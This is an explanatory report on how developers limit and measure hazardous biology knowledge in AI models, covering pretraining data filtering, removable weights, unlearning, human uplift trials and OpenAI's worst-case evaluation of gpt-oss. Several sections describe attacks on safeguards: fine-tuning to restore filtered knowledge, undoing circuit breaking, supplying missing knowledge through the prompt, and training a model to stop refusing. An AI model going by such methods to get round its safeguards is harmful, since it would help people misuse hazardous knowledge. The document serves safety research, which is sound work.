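The blocklist alone removed 8.4% of the web pages. All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach that total, so the training data differs almost only in content. The computing contract for all the training runs came to $476,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a leading model.

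The table compares the unfiltered model with the two filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues studied most. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options visible | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier review in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

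Filtering did not clearly harm general ability. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, guessing the final word of a passage, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improves a model.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions, minus any that the blocklist caught. Both improved by about two points on hazardous biology, so the gap between them stayed the same.

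Other models could guess the answers to 405 of the questions from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 73% of these right and the blocklist model 49%. If guessing took only test-taking skill, filtering out biology should not have lowered the score, so some of the apparent guessing must draw on biology too.

### How much further training the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with two passes through the WMDP papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology.

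O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips and used less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training. An attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. The researchers expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data than running more training, since the WMDP papers are only a fairly harmless stand-in for what a weapons maker would need.

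The researchers also tried to misinform the models, rather than just keep them ignorant, by adding documents full of false biology to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

A newer paper, *DETER* (2026), reports a much less encouraging result. It removed medical text from the training data, then measured how much medical text the filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest scale tested, 100,000 tokens (about ten long papers) were enough. Adding training steps that worked against medical knowledge raised the figure to 2.09 million, still 0.01% of the original training.

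These numbers don't directly contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, who measured answers to exam questions. A model can get better at predicting papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, before it has learned many facts. But the gap between 100,000 tokens and 300 million is so large that quoting any single figure as the strength of filtering could mislead.

### Anthropic's filter, and filtering word by word

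Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without. The filter lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the model lost a third of its lead:

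(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' two filtered models lost 42% and 50% of the lead when the answer options were shown, and most or all of it when the options were hidden. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, ordinary science, mathematics, code or prose.

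The most accurate classifier on test documents was a large model with written instructions about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on everything, so a small classifier made a first selection and the large one checked it. Models trained on the filtered data answered slightly more of the hazardous questions correctly than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training data differed too much from the test documents, which language models had written. A developer can't tell how good a filter is from its accuracy on test documents and has to train a model to find out.

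Filtering whole documents also misses stray passages on the unwanted topic. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from snippets quoted in English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They either excluded the medical tokens when adjusting the model's weights or replaced them with a blank marker.

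The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. To predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens, an unfiltered model would need 1/7,000 of the computation that model had used. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one wrote in a free answer that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filtered models did slightly worse on biology, which borders on medicine, and no worse on other subjects.

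Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Blanking out text was harder to undo than removing whole documents. The largest model trained on blanked-out text needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as one treated with RMU, an unlearning method from the makers of WMDP. With whole-document filtering, the model needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

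### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

If a filter misses a hazardous document, the document stays in the training data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that is less affected by such mistakes. The developer keeps the hazardous documents but lets them change only a reserved part of the model, and deletes that part after training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Training documents labelled "biology" change only the reserved weights. For documents known to be about something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled documents can change any of the weights, but in practice they mostly change those that already handle their subject, so knowledge from unlabelled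 biology documents also tends to end up in the reserved weights.

They measured how much still escapes in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. Of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens carried no label. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%.

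Filtering would give 100% leakage, because the model would learn from every document the filter missed. In the experiments, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, which has about 137 million tokens of biology articles. The table shows how much biology text it took to bring each version back to the level of a model trained on everything.

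| Method | Biology tokens needed | Share of Wikipedia's biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 13 million | 9% |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million | 62% |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million | 67% |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million | 67% |

Deleting the reserved weights was as robust as using the stricter filter, and the model kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. This method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

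*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, uses a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. A company could turn on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

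Roland and colleagues score a model on a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict that subject equally well, so a score of 1 means no loss. In a test where only half the data had labels, filtering left a score of 0.85 on the subjects to be removed, and GRAM left 0.60. With full labels, GRAM closely matched filtering at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap to an unfiltered model widened with size. The researchers ran the two largest sizes only once. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

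The method works much less well on a model that has already learned the material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous biology knowledge in trained models into removable parts called experts. Applying the rule of Shilov and colleagues alone and then deleting the experts left a WMDP score of 68.4%, because the rule doesn't remove knowledge already stored in the other weights. Even the paper's full method needed a separate step to remove the remaining knowledge.

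### Why halving the biology data made no visible difference

OpenAI took a milder approach with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused an earlier model's filter for weapons-related text and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They trained both to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it didn't. The biology scores of gpt-oss were about what its general ability would predict.

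The most likely explanation is that removing half of the data is too little to make a noticeable difference. If, for illustration, a model gained two points on a biology test each time its biology data doubled, halving the data would lower its score by two points, which is easy to miss. Removing 98% of the data would undo more than five doublings and lower the score by about 11 points. The half-labelled test of Roland and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since filtering out only the labelled half of a subject left the model at 0.85 of normal training.

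Scale is a weaker explanation. The gpt-oss model is far larger than the others in this section, but Roland and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, found that filtering had more effect on larger models. However, their experiments measured how well a model predicts text, and the gpt-oss tests are more demanding. Some require finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, which a model that reasons well may be able to do with patchy knowledge. But Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities also depend on combining facts about the world, and that restoring the filtered documents might make gpt-oss more dangerous.

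The comparison is also looser than the others because gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained matched pairs of models. Nobody has reported training a version of gpt-oss on the full biology data. The result is good evidence that a modest cut to the training data can fail, but we can infer little from it about thorough filtering.

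### Knowledge from the prompt or from a search

Even thorough filtering limits only the knowledge stored in the model. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a user can put the missing knowledge back through the prompt. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes every trace of tigers, the model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, because it needs them for other animals. A user can then describe a tiger in those terms, and the model can answer questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and the model would lose its concept of zebras.

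The argument applies even to a model that was never trained on data about tigers, so no improvement in unlearning can answer it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They offer no experiment to support the argument. It is strongest when the user knows only part of what they need.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of this by putting the relevant abstract into the prompt, and found that filtering then gave little protection. Circuit breaking reduced the models' use of the abstract, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The test didn't show whether a filtered model can assemble an answer from scattered hints, which is closer to the tiger example and probably to real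 misuse.

Search tools make this weakness easier to exploit, because the user no longer has to find the right document. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology, most of the improvement came from ending its refusals and letting it browse the web. A company that runs its own model could use the same weakness to its advantage by keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

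### What "never learned" means for a reference model

A filtered model can still gain hazardous knowledge from documents its filter misses. A filter that catches 98% of 100,000 hazardous documents would leave 2,000 in the reference model's training data. Filters can also remove useful documents. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues includes "inactivated vaccine", "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", so their filtered models were trained without a lot of ordinary medical science. Capping another model's biology knowledge at the level of these models would also limit its knowledge of vaccines.

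Developers also have to choose which data to count as part of the subject. Shilov and colleagues tested two filters that removed every Wikipedia article labelled as biology. The stricter filter also removed articles on medicine and chemistry, which contain some biology, so the model trained with it knew less biology. Developers of biological models have made this choice differently. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2, which models genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants), while ESM3-open, which models proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

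A model can also infer some of the filtered-out knowledge from the remaining data. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, a small model that had never trained on stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through training. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they got larger, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can therefore widen even as the filtered models improve. If a developer trained a new reference model at each larger size with the same filter, the cap would allow a little more hazardous knowledge each time.

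## Trials of what a model adds to people's abilities

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model, whereas tests of filtered and unlearned models measure what the model knows. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give everyone the same task. One group works with the model, and the control group has only comparison tools such as a search engine. The control group takes the place of the reference model, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

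Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and effort, apart from chance differences. If people chose their own group, the most confident computer users might all pick the model, and the trial would partly measure their confidence.

Such trials are slow and expensive, and few companies have published any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI companies and lists a trial for only one of them, Anthropic.

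### Trials with written plans

Two early trials date from the beginning of 2024. The research institute RAND had teams play attackers planning a large biological attack, some with a language model and some without. OpenAI had biologists and students answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that both trials involved planning and looking things up, with no laboratory work.

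Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it released in May 2025, helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the steps such a project requires.

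| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 points |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable. It expected significant additional risk from a ratio of 5 or more, or from a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided it was too close to that limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

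That caution was sensible, because the trial was too small to distinguish a ratio of 2.53 from one of 2.8. If the ±13% is the spread between participants and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 1.75 to 3.6. No model could have reached the upper limit of 5 for the ratio in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high. If "raw uplift" means the gain in percentage points, its upper limit of 80 was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible gain was 75.

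Anthropic set a harder task for Claude Opus 4.5, asking PhD-level experts to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Before the trial, it registered two results that would be an important warning: an average score more than twice the control group's (a relative limit), and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the group with the model (an absolute limit). The experts with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group and averaged 5.8 critical failures. In earlier trials, the score ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

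Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one of them on virology protocols. Two outside summaries, *Section 2* and *Claude Mythos Preview*, give an average of 4.3 critical failures for participants with the model. If Anthropic scored the protocols the same way for both models, this average is below the limit of 4.5 it had set for Opus 4.5.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic relies more on expert opinion. Specialists worked with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. These ratings are still relative, since each point on the scale refers to a search engine or a kind of expert,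 but the experts had to guess what those alternatives would have provided.

The same card describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. Seven of the nine participants who were asked thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team used it, so there was no comparison with teams working without it.

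Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It had already concluded in the card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* nevertheless urges the company to run larger evaluations with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

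### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks without human guidance. They had to find suitable methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

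The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block hazardous requests). The other 76 participants had only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

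Four participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the control group. The models seemed to help with growing cells, which 68.8% of participants managed with them and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

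Finishing a task is a crude measure when hardly anyone finishes, so Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that the models typically increased success 1.42-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave a modest benefit, but it is also compatible with no benefit. Developers have since released much stronger models.

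### Novices at a computer

A trial published in the same month found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding task, either with models or without them.

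After statistical adjustment, models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The table shows two of the virology tests, with scores for experts who worked without AI.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time. The written results also come from very few people, so one or two unusual participants could have shifted them.

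Pay may have widened the gap too. Most participants on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues see this as a protection against cheating, since nobody gained by secretly using a model. But it also gave people little reason to struggle with a hard question, which matters more for those without a model because they have to work harder to get a decent answer. A determined attacker would probably get more out of a search engine than these volunteers did.

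### Why laboratory and written results differ

Part of the difference comes from scoring. A written plan can earn partial credit, while an attempt to grow a virus either succeeds or fails. In Anthropic's trial, participants with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, but every participant made critical failures. Anthropic says of the later virology trial that even one such failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. If only plans without critical failures counted as successes, both groups in the Opus 4 trial would score zero, and the 38-point uplift would disappear.

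Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or recognising when they look unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Novices are also bad at noticing when a model is wrong. For the DNA task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to order the right things. A wrong answer can waste days of work in a laboratory, whereas it affects only one question on a computer test.

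Laboratory results are not always the better guide. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, especially the DNA assembly. A real attacker would also have to obtain equipment and materials, and models are good at the written work of planning how to do that. An attacker who already has laboratory skills might need help only with the written part, and a cap based on laboratory trials with novices would miss what the model adds for that person.

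### What the control group may use

Anthropic says it compares its models with the internet because that is "the most easily accessible alternative". But a search engine may now answer a question with an AI summary before the user opens a page, so a control group with ordinary web access may be using a language model without trying to.

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 50% succeed with it. If a third of the control group gets full help from AI answers, its success rate rises to

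(2/3) × 20% + (1/3) × 50% = 30%.

The measured uplift falls from 30 points to 20, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.67, although the model is the same.

Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search tab that shows no AI summaries, but concede that participants could have used a model elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasionally using AI for help. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Anthropic says its control groups had "basic internet resources", which may or may not have included AI summaries.

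A trial that blocks AI answers uses a pre-AI baseline, while one that allows them measures what a new model adds to the tools people already have, which is closer to a post-AI baseline. Either comparison can be reasonable, but the result of one can't be substituted for the result of the other.

An earlier model is a more demanding reference than no model. In Anthropic's virology trials, the published scores and ratios imply that control groups averaged about 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial and 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial. The table compares the Opus 4.5 group, which averaged 0.668, with three possible references.

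| Reference for Opus 4.5 | Reference score | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only, four days | 0.34 | 1.97 | 33 points |
| Internet only, two days (from the Opus 4 trial) | 0.27 | 2.4 | 39 points |
| Claude Opus 4, two days | 0.50 | 1.3 | 17 points |

Anthropic used the comparison in the top row, which is the fairest because both groups had four days. Using the control group from the earlier trial would have put the ratio well over the limit of 2. The gain over people using Opus 4 is about half the gain in the top row, and even that may be too high because those people had only two days. Opus 4.5 would easily have passed a rule that allowed each model 20 points more than its predecessor.

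The materials that researchers give participants can also affect a trial's result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, on designing a virus, every participant received the published paper that describes the method. The control group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, which is not a clear difference. The researchers suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped most. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

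### Ratios and differences

Zhang and colleagues summarise their main result by saying that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The rise in accuracy itself, from about 5% to 17%, is 3.4-fold, or 12 percentage points. Using those rounded figures, the ratio of odds is

(17/83) / (5/95) = 3.9,

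and rounding accounts for the rest of the gap to 4.16. The 95% range for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87.

The choice of measure can even change which of two models looks worse.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2.5 | 3 points | 2.6 |
| 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 30 points | 3.5 |

The model in the top row adds more as measured by the ratio. But if 1,000 people attempted the task, that model would produce 30 extra successes and the other would produce 300.

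This is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating added risk as an absolute difference, a point it illustrates by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. An absolute difference is also easier to use in an estimate of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calculates risk from the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. A rise of three percentage points in the chance of success can go straight into that calculation, but a 2.5-fold rise can't be used without the starting rate. The same paper cites work that estimates the danger if the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza rose by 10 percentage points.

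Like the bound for near access-freeness, a cap stated as a ratio becomes looser as the reference improves. For example, a cap that lets a model at most double people's success rate restricts nothing once the control group succeeds half the time.

Ratios have an advantage over differences when a trial is much easier than the real task. Suppose a model raises success from 40% to 70% in a trial, but only one real attacker in 1,000 would succeed without it. Adding the trial's 30-point difference to that 0.1% would give an absurd 30.1%. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.75 gives 0.175%, and applying the odds ratio of 3.5 gives about 0.35%. Both are plausible, but the odds ratio implies more than three times as many extra successes, and the trial can't show which is right. Researchers should therefore publish both groups' success rates so that others can calculate the measure they need. A cap should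 limit the difference expected in the real task, and whoever sets it should state the success rate they assume without the model.

### What a null result shows

A trial can find no significant difference even when the model does add to people's abilities. Hong and colleagues planned the laboratory trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did in both groups, which left the trial with little statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If they had tripled the odds, it would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

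For a cap, the 95% range matters more than whether the result is significant. The range for the ratio of success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success to about a quarter or raised it about 2.6-fold. In percentage points, a standard approximation puts the range at about 10 points worse to 7 points better. The trial would therefore support a claim that these models added less than 10 points on these tasks, but not that they added less than 3 points or less than doubled success.

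Small groups leave even more room for error. If nobody in a group of nine produces a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 28%. At that rate, all nine would fail about 5% of the time. Anthropic's finding that every participant made critical failures is therefore weak evidence about how often people in a larger group would succeed.

A rule that lets a model pass whenever a trial finds no significant uplift would reward developers for running small trials. A better rule would require the upper end of the estimated range of uplift to fall below the allowed amount, which generally takes many more participants than detecting a large effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* similarly advises setting thresholds with a margin of safety for uncertain estimates.

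The control group needs as much care as the group with the model. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI. It found existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the differences reliably, and it proposes a checklist for designing and reporting such baselines. Readers of an uplift trial would need to know at least who was in the control group, which tools they had, how long they worked and what they earned for doing well. Changing any of these can move the result by more than a typical allowance.

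A trial can also find little uplift because people use the model badly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used the same kind of model. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models alone scored 49% and the novices with models 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough. But if users become more skilled or their software improves, an open-weight model could provide more uplift several years after its release than it did in the trial, even with the same weights.

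## The gpt-oss release as a case study

Developers often rely on test scores instead of uplift trials when they decide whether to release a model's weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the decision should take account of marginal risk, measured against closed models or older technology such as web search. They propose six steps for each kind of misuse:

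1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six didn't show that open-weight models added risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

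The steps can lead to opposite verdicts for different threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had used an open-weight model for it. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because people can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a specific person and the available defences are weak.

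A finding of low marginal risk can go out of date within two years. The verdict on software flaws rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, which looks much weaker now. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks without human guidance.

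Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness or cover unforeseen risks.

### What OpenAI compared

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. To estimate the worst case, it first tried to train the larger of the two models to be highly capable in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues then compared that model with two kinds of reference model.

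One reference model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. If gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too, so o3 served in place of a fixed limit.

Wallace and colleagues assessed marginal risk through a comparison with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer has few ways to intervene once the weights are public.

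The table combines the results of Wallace and colleagues with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) to show how the specially trained gpt-oss performed.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | lower | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
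| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | lower | significantly above all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | about equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points lower | not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | equal, at 0% | not compared |

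The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is too small to matter. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. The model card reports results for the released version, where o3 scores higher. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts o3's lead at 1.2 points.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

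TroubleshootingBench is the clearest exception to the finding that gpt-oss added little capability. For this test, scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, and the models had to work out what had gone wrong. Even without the special training, gpt-oss did significantly better than competing open-weight models. The test is probably closer to helping someone at a laboratory bench than a multiple-choice exam is, so this lead deserves extra attention. Still, every model scored below 36.4%, the threshold OpenAI set at the 80th percentile of its human experts' scores.

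The evidence on cybersecurity is thinner. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not measure what it added beyond other open-weight models. Also, no model succeeded on the simulated networks without hints, so those tests couldn't separate strong models from weak ones.

### How well the comparison supports the conclusion

OpenAI did not give the rival models the same special training, and it ran most of its own tests on them without web browsing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. This error exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, so correcting it would strengthen the claim that gpt-oss added little. For example, if gpt-oss led a rival by four points after training, and the same training would have raised the rival's score by three, the true lead would be one point. Wallace and colleagues also compared the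 models without special training or browsing, and on most tests at least one rival scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

Other errors could make gpt-oss look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's full ability, partly because their training sets were small and their software tools were simple. A determined attacker might do better, and nobody knows whether the same effort would improve rival models as much.

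The reference also changed during the assessment. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had already finished its analysis by then, but OpenAI ran its own follow-up tests and found the new models competitive with the specially trained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished before they came out, gpt-oss would have seemed to add more, because the only comparison would have been with R1-0528, which gpt-oss beat on SecureBio's tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

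OpenAI reports that no single open-weight model consistently beat the others in biology. It claims that on most tests at least one of them came close to gpt-oss, though the closest rival could differ from test to test. Combining the rivals this way makes the reference stronger than any one of them. Suppose one rival scores 60% and 40% on two tests, another scores 40% and 60%, and a new model scores 60% on both. The new model only matches the best rival on each test, but it averages 60% while each rival averages 50%. The combined reference is fair if attackers can switch between models and know which to use for each step, but Williams and colleagues doubted that they always can.

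A bigger problem is that neither the paper nor the model card states how large a lead would have been too large. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss would have failed against R1-0528 with an allowance of two points but passed with an allowance of five. Random error also makes such small gaps hard to judge. SecureBio's virology test had 101 questions, so a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way. Averaging four tests narrows the margin, but Wallace and colleagues concede that noise makes it hard to say definitively whether two models are comparable.

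OpenAI also has not published the limit behind the comparison with o3. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR also points out that o3 was close to High and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model slightly weaker than o3 therefore has little margin below High.

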